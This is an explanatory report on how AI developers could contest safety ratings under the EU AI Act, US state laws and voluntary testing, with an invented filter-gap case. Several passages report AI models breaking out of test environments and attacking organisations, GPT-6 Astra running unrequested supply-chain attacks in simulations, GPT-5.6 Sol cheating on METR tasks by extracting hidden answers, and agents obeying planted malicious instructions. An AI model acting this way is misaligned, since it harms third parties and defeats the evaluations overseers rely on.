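The EU has the most detailed procedure. Under its AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The office has been able to enforce these companies' duties since 2 August 2026, with help from a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

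| Step | What the Commission can do | How the developer can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Ask for documents, and fine the developer for misleading answers | Ask for more time |
| Evaluation | Test the model, or have outside experts test it | Object to an expert |
| Measures | Ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Reply, or offer commitments |
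| Preliminary findings | Set out what it thinks the developer did wrong | See the evidence and reply in writing |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Ask the EU courts to cancel or reduce it |

The AI Office can test a model to check whether the developer is complying, if documents don't show this, or to investigate a "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm, such as from help with biological weapons). *Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets these conditions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed procedure. Testers can get as much access as the developer's employees have, including to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

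The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests. This stops the developer from watching the testers, but may leave it with no record of what the testers did. A developer that thinks the testers set up its model badly would then have to rely on the Commission's records to make its case.

The developer can object that an outside expert isn't independent or qualified, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that basis only if the evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the objection. The developer has no right to comment on the choice of tests, although the AI Office may discuss the developer's own testing with the developer beforehand.

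### The "systemic risk" label

The EU's nearest equivalent to a rating is its classification of some models as having systemic risk. The label applies to a model, not to a particular fault, and has only one level. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models have extra duties, including testing them, reducing their risks and reporting serious incidents.

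A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission that its model has crossed the threshold. It files the notification through an online platform, according to the Commission's guidelines. In the notification, it can argue that the model is an exception and doesn't present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the systemic-risk label applies.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. The developer can ask it to reconsider after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The NRC's appeal rules are nearly the opposite, since they exclude unexpected discoveries.

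### The right to be heard

If the Commission wants a developer to change or withdraw a model, the developer's basic rights come from a general EU law on product safety, which *Article 94* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) applies to AI models. Under that law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the authority must state its exact grounds, tell the company how to challenge the decision, and give it at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency the authority can act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

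Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. A developer could dispute whether the concern was serious or whether the tests substantiated it, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for either.

The developer can also offer commitments during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office. If the Commission makes them binding, it can declare that it has no further grounds for action. As with settlements in mining, this can end the dispute without anyone deciding who was right about the risk.

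Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, while the NRC allows 40. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence, so a long technical report like Dominion's could probably go in an annex. The Commission can extend the deadline, but it doesn't have to consider anything that arrives late.

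The procedure has no equivalent of the NRC's regulatory conference. Companies in EU competition cases can ask for an oral hearing, but AI developers have only the right to reply in writing. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation, it can take interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market.

A business that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. If the complaint leads to a case, the Commission must hear the business's views before dropping it.

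### Seeing the evidence

Once the developer has the preliminary findings, it can ask for the Commission's file. It gets every document mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. In most cases it can also have the whole file disclosed without redactions, but only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts.

The outside advisers can't share what they read with the developer. If the Commission relied on a rival's confidential test results, the developer's researchers might be best able to tell whether the comparison was unfair, but they would not be allowed to see it. The advisers have one week to ask for a version they can show the company.

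Developers cannot see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. A developer sees more of the file than an NRC licensee does, but may not learn how the Commission's staff weighed a doubtful test result.

The Commission plans similar rules for AI systems it supervises directly, such as AI features in the largest online platforms. Its draft of 12 October would also limit access to outside advisers, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Consultation on the draft ended on 9 November.

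### Going to the EU courts

The EU courts can review any decision the Commission takes under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. A developer normally has two months to bring a case. The developer has to wait for a decision, because the Court of Justice held in *IBM v Commission* (1981), a competition case, that a company can't challenge preliminary objections on their own.

On complex technical questions, EU judges usually leave the assessment to the Commission. They do check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and that it supports the Commission's conclusions, as the Court explained in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). This standard is close to arbitrary-and-capricious review in the US.

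Judges have much more power over a fine. Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the Court can "cancel, reduce or increase" it. Suppose the Commission fined a developer €50 million for failing to assess a risk for three years, and the developer showed that the failure lasted only one year. The judges could lower the fine without sending the case back. If the Commission had instead ordered the developer to withdraw its model, the judges could cancel the order but not replace it with a milder one.

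When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider how serious the violation was (its "gravity"). A developer can challenge that judgment in the Court, and such a lawsuit is the nearest thing in AI regulation to an appeal against a significance rating. However, the Act doesn't define levels of gravity, and a developer who sues risks a larger fine.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has asked for information but, as far as is publicly known, has not issued preliminary findings or a fine. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents model providers. Some requests were about safety and outside testing. Others,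 sent to more than 30 companies, were about copyright and training data.

The first serious dispute is likely to involve OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during security tests. In October, the Commission asked both companies about the incidents, and it received their answers on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* on the French technology site KultureGeek.

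The Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December but might wait until January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market, not to those still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the Act would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. The Commission can also cite the duty to assess systemic risks that arise during a model's development.

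The companies may not need to contest how dangerous the incidents were, because the Commission would have no violation to punish if the Act didn't apply. TVA made a similar argument at Browns Ferry, that there was no performance deficiency to rate. The courts would decide for themselves whether the Act applied, and test results would be of little help to either side.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. "Large" means the company had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and has trained a model above a set computing threshold. Developers must publish safety information when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

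The law doesn't require an independent audit, because legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they write the summary themselves and can include their objections to an evaluator's conclusions.

The office that receives incident reports doesn't rate them. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, by suing for up to $1 million per violation, so a developer would dispute an allegation in court, where it could present its own evidence and witnesses. The court would have to decide whether the developer broke the law, but not how dangerous its model was.

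New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general again has to go to court to collect them.

Two other California bills, neither of which became law in 2025, were about the people who check AI systems. An early version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits, so a developer denied certification would have had a strong reason to dispute the decision. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct.

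A developer that disagrees with an auditor it hired can usually rely only on its contract, a public reply or a second opinion. Financial auditors have professional regulators that can discipline them for bad work, but AI auditing has no established equivalent. AB 1405's reporting system would have been a small step towards one.

### Voluntary audits and government testing

In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor's criticism under it would not be a government finding, so the company would have nothing official to appeal.

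The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models with their developers' cooperation. It can't order a developer to change a model or keep it off the market, but its results matter because governments and customers read them.

In September the institute reported on an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a simulation, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

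A developer could accept these numbers but dispute what they mean for the public, since customers don't use the model with its filters off. It could publish its own tests, ask the institute for a correction or a rerun, or refuse to cooperate next time. Refusing would look bad, but the institute depends on access to models, so the possibility of refusal gives the developer some influence.

A government can also test a model without the developer's help if anyone can download it. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. DeepSeek had no hearing or appeal, but because its model is public, it or anyone else can run similar tests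 and publish the results, which may settle the facts better than a hearing would.

### Levels that developers give themselves

OpenAI's "Critical" level comes from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the process. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

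OpenAI doesn't need to appeal its own rating, because it can change the rating or its definition. People who think a rating is too low have no formal way to challenge it, but they can publish their own evidence or complain to a regulator.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cyber risk, and the group said the company had not applied the safeguards that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

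Both sides accepted the High level but disagreed about what it required. Under SB 53, only the attorney general could have taken the question to court, and a judge would then have had to interpret a framework that OpenAI wrote and can revise. Developers have some reason to keep their frameworks vague, because precise promises are easier to enforce.

Regulators could still contradict a self-assigned level. The AI Office could test a model and find a risk that the developer missed, and California's attorney general could sue if a developer misled the public about a catastrophic risk. California's law protects reasonable statements made in good faith, so a wrong level would not by itself be grounds for a lawsuit.

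Some private groups also grade developers. For example, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. Companies can answer the institute's questions before it publishes the index, but the grades have no legal effect, and a developer that disagrees with its grade can only dispute it publicly.

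## Disputing an AI safety rating without a validated risk model

Suppose a regulator rated AI safety findings the way the NRC rates faults at nuclear plants, and a developer thought its rating was too high. The developer could check the regulator's facts and procedure, as a nuclear licensee can, but neither side would have a validated risk model, meaning one whose estimates people have checked against experience or independent evidence well enough to rely on them for the decision at hand. The same model may be good enough for choosing which weakness to fix first and still be too rough for choosing between a White and a Yellow rating.

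### How well validated nuclear models are

The usual way to check a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened later. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flood models, which actuaries can compare with flood records.

Core damage accidents are too rare to show whether the final estimate of a nuclear probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is right. Only one US commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, has had an accident that melted much of its core. Even if all 95 US reactors had a fault at the threshold between White and Yellow, the NRC would expect only about one extra core damage accident in a thousand years.

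Engineers can check the parts of a PRA, though. Pumps, valves and diesel generators have run for decades at dozens of similar plants, and the NRC publishes industry-wide failure rates for them. Licensees that rely on a PRA in a request to the NRC normally have outside engineers review it against a national standard. Analysts also know where the models are weakest, for example on human error, rare floods and faults that disable several machines at once.

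The nuclear industry's risk models took a long time to develop. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large study to break a reactor accident into smaller events and multiply their probabilities. In 1978 an outside review group concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Even the 1975 study could draw on failure records for pumps and valves, while AI risk models have very little comparable data.

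### Risk models for frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. The modelled catastrophes haven't happened, and near misses are poorly documented. The models may also leave out whole kinds of attack, so some participants thought many current methods give only a lower limit on the risk.

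A PRA works best when engineers can list the ways a machine may fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) argues that the method needs substantial changes because AI systems adapt to new settings and are hard to inspect. In the paper's version, assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities and the ways they could lead to harm, put each risk in a band, and write down their assumptions. They don't try to calculate a precise probability from past failures, so the method is closer to rating a finding with an NRC flowchart than to calculating a core damage frequency.

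The most detailed numerical attempt is about cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each one multiplies four quantities:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

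The researchers first used threat reports and past cases to estimate each quantity for attackers with little or no AI, then estimated how it would change for attackers whose AI reached a given score on two standard hacking tests. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one kind of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To cover the other kinds with fewer resources, the researchers had language models stand in for the experts, and a human expert looked over the results for implausible figures.

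Current AI raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine cases. State espionage was one of the exceptions, and it shows how the method can affect the answer. All the main quantities fell when the attackers got AI. The simulated experts saw little benefit for these attackers and gave much narrower ranges than the baseline, which had a long tail of bad outcomes. The narrower ranges cut off part of that tail and pulled the average down. A developer that cited this result on appeal as evidence that its model makes spying less dangerous would be making a poor argument.

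The human experts disagreed most about quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and disagreed more as the AI's assumed abilities grew. Better data would be hard to get because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but published them so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

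*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that filters and similar safeguards keep risk low. The developer pays skilled testers to get past the safeguards and records how long it takes them. It then estimates how many amateur attackers would have that much time and how likely they would be to succeed. It multiplies the expected number of attempts, the average chance of success and the damage per success to get the yearly risk.

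Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model usually helps more than none. A developer can compensate for the uncertainty by choosing the more pessimistic value, but Clymer and colleagues warn that doing this too often amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies needlessly.

Researchers can still validate parts of these risk models. In an uplift study, researchers give an AI model to some volunteers but not others and compare how well the two groups do at a task. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing such results with the risk model's estimate before using them as inputs. Researchers can also vary one input at a time. If the estimate barely changes, an error in that input does little harm, but this check can't show that the risk model as a whole matches the real world.

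### GPT-5.6 Sol: three results from one test

Even a measurement of what a model can do, only one input to a risk estimate, can depend heavily on the method. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

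The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
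| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest. There is a case for each way of scoring. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, but it may have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate its ability. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. As a result, the interval in the second row reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

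If a regulator had a stricter rule for models above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below that threshold on the standard method and above it on the other two. OpenAI and the regulator could agree about every test run and still disagree about whether the stricter rule applied.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Review bodies usually accept documented judgments of this kind. A critic would find it hard to prove this one wrong, but could fairly say that the time horizon did little to support it.

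Estimating real harm from test results adds more uncertainty. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, said it is very difficult to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

### The case that AI ratings would be easy to contest

All this uncertainty could make AI ratings easy to contest. The reasoning has four steps:

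1. A rating depends on estimates, such as how many people tried to misuse a model.
2. Nobody has data good enough to settle these estimates, so a reasonable expert could choose a different value for each.
3. Different values would often lead to a different rating.
4. A rating is easy to contest if reasonable changes to its assumptions would change it.

The second step is too broad because only some of the estimates are very uncertain. Others are ordinary facts that a company's logs may show, such as when a safeguard stopped working and how many people used the product in that time.

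The third step is sound for wide ranges like METR's, but a regulator could avoid the problem by putting each finding in the highest band the evidence allows. Changes to the middle of the range would then not affect the rating. To get a lower rating, the developer would have to rule out the worst case, which is harder.

The fourth step is the weakest because a developer that offers a different reasonable estimate has shown only that the regulator could have chosen another rating, not that it should have. Since more than one estimate can be reasonable, the regulator can also answer a lower estimate with a higher one.

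### The case that they would be hard to contest

The same lack of data supports the opposite conclusion:

1. To get a rating changed, a developer has to show that it is wrong, not just that another rating was possible.
2. To show that a risk estimate is wrong, the developer needs a yardstick that both sides accept, such as failure data or a validated model.
3. AI risk has no such yardstick.
4. When nobody can show an error, reviewers accept the regulator's judgment as long as the regulator documented its reasons.

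A developer could object to the second step because a rating can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the risk estimate. The regulator may have multiplied incorrectly, misread a log, skipped part of its own procedure or treated two similar companies differently. The third step will become less true as uplift studies accumulate, at least for parts of the estimate. Reviewers also don't accept every documented judgment. A court can reject a model that doesn't fit the case or a reason that contradicts the evidence.

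The first step matters most because it assumes that the developer has the burden of proof. Bank regulators have put the burden on the bank, but in mining the government has to prove that a "significant and substantial" label is justified. Without a validated risk model, an AI regulator that had to prove a finding was Yellow rather than White could lose many appeals for lack of evidence, and a developer that had to disprove the rating would lose the same appeals for the same reason.

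### Testing both against the three senses of "contestable"

Most of the disagreement disappears once "contestable" has a single meaning. If it means only that a developer can get a hearing, neither argument settles the matter. The first shows that a developer would have plenty to say at a hearing, but the law determines whether the developer has a right to one. A company whose model a government institute tests voluntarily has no such right today.

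Without a validated risk model, evidence can settle disputes about the factual parts of an AI safety rating, but few others. The rest of the rating depends on open assumptions, which make it easy to object but hard to establish who is correct.

The third meaning is that the regulator will change the rating if the developer turns out to be right. Both arguments miss that "right" may have no clear meaning when four ratings are all reasonable. A developer can be clearly right that a log shows five days rather than 11, but not that two people rather than six were trying to build a weapon, unless someone catches them.

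The two conclusions are therefore compatible. Developers could easily object to an AI rating, but most of their objections would be hard to win unless the regulator had the burden of proof.

### A filter that was off for 11 days

An invented case shows how wide the range can be. A developer offers one model through its website, its app and a partner's product. A filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons. After a software update, the filter stops running on the partner's product, and nobody notices for 11 days.

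The regulator, also invented, borrows the NRC's colours and rates the finding by the number of successful attacks it would expect the gap to have added:

expected added successes = serious attempts during the gap × added chance that each succeeds

Experts estimate that there were between 0.1 and 10 serious attempts, where 0.1 means roughly a one in ten chance that anyone tried. They think the missing filter raised each attempt's chance of success by between 0.001 and 0.1. The expected number of added successes is therefore between 0.0001 and 1, a 10,000-fold range. The regulator's thresholds between colours are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so the range covers all four colours.

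The regulator doesn't need to favour either side to reach any of them. It only has to choose a way of turning the two ranges into one number:

| How the regulator combines the ranges | Expected added successes | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value of each | 0.0001 | Green |
| Middle value of each (1 attempt, 0.01 added chance) | 0.01 | White, exactly on the line |
| Average, if the two quantities are unrelated | 0.046 | Yellow |
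| Average, if they rise and fall together | 0.11 | Red |
| Highest value of each | 1 | Red |

The middle values and averages are calculated as if each factor of ten within a range were equally likely, so 0.1 to 1 attempts is as likely as 1 to 10. The averages are higher than the middle values because a few very bad possibilities raise them.

The fourth row is as defensible as the third. A model that gives attackers more help may also attract more of them, in which case both quantities would be high together. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume their inputs are unrelated, although this is rarely justified. The number of possible connections also grows quickly, from ten pairs in a model with five inputs to 45 in a model with ten.

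The colours aren't equally likely, however. If the quantities are unrelated, the true figure has a 12.5% chance of being in the Green band, 37.5% for White, 37.5% for Yellow and 12.5% for Red. A developer rated Red would have a better argument than one rated Yellow, but neither could show that its rating was impossible.

Both sides can check the length of the gap, but it has little effect on the rating. If they found from logs that the filter was off for only five days, the third row's estimate would fall from 0.046 to 0.021, which is still Yellow. In the nuclear pump example, 20 fewer days moved the finding from White to Green. The risk per day was much better known in that case, so the number of days could decide the colour.

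Better evidence would narrow the range but might not settle the rating. Suppose the partner's logs show at most one suspicious account, so the regulator lowers its upper limit from 10 attempts to 1. An uplift study then finds that the model adds no more than 0.01 to an attacker's chance of success. The range is now 0.0001 to 0.01, so Yellow and Red are no longer defensible, but Green and White still are.

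The developer could also cite the model by Clymer and colleagues, which counts only attempts that take an amateur more than two weeks, so nobody could start and finish one in an 11-day gap. The regulator could reply that an attacker might already have been halfway through, or might have spent the 11 days collecting answers to use later. Their simulation does allow for attackers who are partway through when safeguards fail. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, though it could take less with other inputs. Citing the model would also add another assumption to argue about, because the two-week minimum is a modelling choice.

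### The filter finding on appeal and in court

Suppose the regulator used the average of 0.046 to rate the finding Yellow, and the developer appealed under rules copied from the NRC. The developer would need one of the NRC's three grounds, and it couldn't appeal a modelling assumption that staff had justified in writing.

| The developer's argument | Under the NRC's appeal rules | In a court that agreed to hear the case |
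|---|---|---|
| A second filter on the partner's product kept working | Qualifies if the developer told staff before the final rating and they didn't consider it | Strong, if staff ignored it |
| The regulator's written method calls for middle values, not averages | Qualifies | Strong, if staff didn't explain the change |
| There were probably 0.5 attempts, not 2 | Excluded if staff gave reasons | Weak, because this is a prediction |
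| The gap lasted five days | Qualifies if staff ignored the logs | The judge may agree but leave the rating, since the colour wouldn't change |
| An uplift study finished six months later found little added risk | Qualifies only if the developer had said it was coming and staff agreed to wait | The judge would probably not consider it |

The NRC's exclusion removes one kind of argument from an appeal, but the same exclusion for AI safety ratings would remove almost everything that decides the colour. The NRC can defend its rule because its models are based on decades of failure data, even if licensees dislike particular inputs. An AI regulator would be protecting assumptions from appeal that few people had tested.

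The exclusion would also give a regulator a reason to put numbers on its guesses. It doesn't protect a flowchart rating like Columbia's, but staff could shield the same kind of judgment from challenge by multiplying two very uncertain numbers. A regulator copying the NRC's rules should therefore limit the exclusion to assumptions that have passed some independent check.

Dropping the exclusion altogether would bring back the long modelling disputes that it prevents.

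A US court applying arbitrary-and-capricious review would probably uphold a White or Yellow rating, and possibly either of the other two, if the regulator had considered the evidence and explained its choice. The number of attackers is the kind of prediction on which the Supreme Court deferred to the NRC in *Baltimore Gas*, but in that case the agency had acknowledged how uncertain its figure was. A regulator that announced 0.046 without the range would be in a weaker position than one that published the whole table and explained why it preferred the average.

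### Appeal rules that could still work

Even without a validated risk model, a regulator could make appeals more useful by choosing questions that evidence can answer. The rules below could work together, and each has drawbacks.

| Rule | Delay | Confidentiality | Pressure towards lower ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish rating criteria in advance | Little in each case, but writing and updating them is slow | Detailed criteria may tell attackers which weaknesses get less attention | Developers lobby over where the lines go |
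| Allow appeals on facts and consistency | Time to check logs and compare cases | Developers need details of their competitors' failures | Developers cite only the most lenient past ratings |
| Use an independent panel | Time to find and brief qualified people | More people see trade secrets and ways around filters | Panel members may want work from developers later |
| Reopen ratings when measurement improves | Disputes may never quite end | New evidence may come from private tests | Developers pay for studies that could lower a rating |
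| Keep the rating in force during the appeal | Safety work doesn't wait | The public may see a rating before the regulator corrects it | Staff may hesitate to issue a high rating that takes effect at once |

#### Criteria fixed in advance

A regulator could publish a rule that rates a finding White if a required filter is off for one to seven days on a public product, and Yellow if it is off for longer. The 11-day gap would then be Yellow, but the five days in the logs would make it White. The length of the gap, which hardly affected the risk estimate, would decide the rating, and both sides could check it.

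The rule might still be a poor measure of danger. Seven days without a filter could be harmless on one product and disastrous on another, and an appeal about the number of days would not reveal this. But the developer would know the rule before the incident, and the argument about the threshold would happen once instead of in every case. Jackson and colleagues expect that thresholds fixed in advance would need simpler, more repeatable models and clearer procedures than exploratory research does.

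Developers currently set many of the criteria themselves. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that companies take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a shared public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them visible without requiring companies to choose in a particular way. The taxonomy would help a regulator see which differences between companies its rating criteria have to cover, though it wouldn't supply the criteria. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it would include how testers treat cheating.

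#### Facts and consistency

A developer could appeal because the regulator got a fact wrong or because it rated a similar finding lower. The second kind of appeal requires only a judgment about which finding was worse, not an estimate of absolute risk. Such comparisons may be more reliable than absolute estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can disagree widely about yearly damage and still agree on which of several safety measures would do the most good.

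For this to work, the regulator would have to publish its past ratings in enough detail to compare, as bank regulators do with summaries of appeals. Early mistakes could also become precedents. If the first filter failure was rated White because staff were inexperienced, every later developer would ask for a White too, and none would ask to be compared with a Red. The regulator could reduce this pressure by letting the panel raise ratings as well as lower them, or by having staff regularly re-rate a sample of old findings, including those rated low.

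Some factual disputes can be settled without an appeal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors show a draft report to the people whose work they audited, who then have a set time to ask for corrections. If the staff or their managers still disagree with the final report, they can appeal to a review board, which meets with them and the auditors. The proposal also includes protection against retaliation, since some credit unions have cited fear of retaliation as a reason not to appeal to their regulator. Companies could adopt this process without a new law, but it only covers internal audits, and an internal board has less reason to upset the company's leaders than an outside one.

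Developers who see a draft may push for softer conclusions as well as factual corrections. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. But it also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator would need a rule that lets developers correct facts and remove confidential material but not veto findings.

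#### An independent panel

Evidence from banking weakly suggests that appeals succeed more often when the reviewer works outside the examination staff. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants supported a similar separation in AI, and thought that an organisation shouldn't provide services to a developer and later audit it. The paper also lists, as a topic for more research, assigning evaluators at random so that a developer can't pick a friendly one.

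Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and many of them have worked for or with the developers. NPR reports that outside evaluators already have less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest with them. A regulator could pay the panel members itself and ban them from working for the developer for a few years afterwards, but a long ban would leave even fewer candidates.

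A panel also needs to see the evidence the staff saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outside assessors need deep and secure access to non-public information to check developers' safety claims. In the filter case, that information might include the partner's logs and the requests the filter would have blocked, some of which could help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues suggest tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general structure of a risk model and trusted technical bodies see the sensitive details. The panel could then publish its reasoning while withholding those details.

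Developers may resist even that. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they worry about trade secrets. The worry is reasonable, but if panels can't publish their decisions, later developers can't use them to argue for consistent treatment, and the public can't tell whether the panel favours anyone.

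#### Reopening a rating when measurement improves

The NRC has no obligation to consider new information after a final rating. This makes sense for a pump, because a better way of measuring pumps is unlikely to appear next year, but the tests for AI are changing. Workshop participants generally agreed that risk models need updating when the evidence changes substantially, not only on fixed dates. Jackson and colleagues list possible triggers, including a new capability evaluation, a new kind of attack and the failure of a core assumption.

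An appeal rule could use the same triggers. The regulator would list the main assumptions behind each rating, with the evidence for each. If a later uplift study showed that the model added at most 0.001 to an attacker's chance of success, staff could find and review every rating that relied on a higher figure. In the filter case, 10 attempts would then add at most 0.01, so a Yellow rating would have to drop to White or Green.

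New evidence can also show that a rating was too low. If developers alone could ask to reopen a case, they would do so only when a study helped them, so the regulator should be able to reopen cases on the same terms. To keep old disputes from taking up too much staff time, it could allow reopening only when a study would move the rating by at least one colour and the rating still has some effect.

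The NRC's own appeal rules include a more modest version of this idea, allowing an appeal panel to recommend changes to the rating procedure even if they would not affect the appeal it is hearing. That power would be useful to an AI regulator, because its early appeals would probably reveal more problems with the rating method than with individual ratings.

#### Whether the rating applies during the appeal

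If a rating took effect only after the appeal, a developer would gain from a long dispute, as mine operators did before 2013. The developer would gain even more than they did, because it might replace the model before the appeal ended. If the rating took full effect immediately, a developer could lose customers over a rating that a panel later lowered.

The regulator could enforce some consequences of the rating during the appeal and postpone others. The developer would have to restore the filter, keep the logs and allow extra testing immediately, since these steps are a relatively small burden and delaying them would be hard to make up for later. Fines and any restriction based only on the colour could wait for the panel's decision. The regulator could publish the rating straight away, marked as under appeal, with the range of estimates behind it. For the 11-day gap, readers would see that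 the rating was Yellow and that White had been about as likely.
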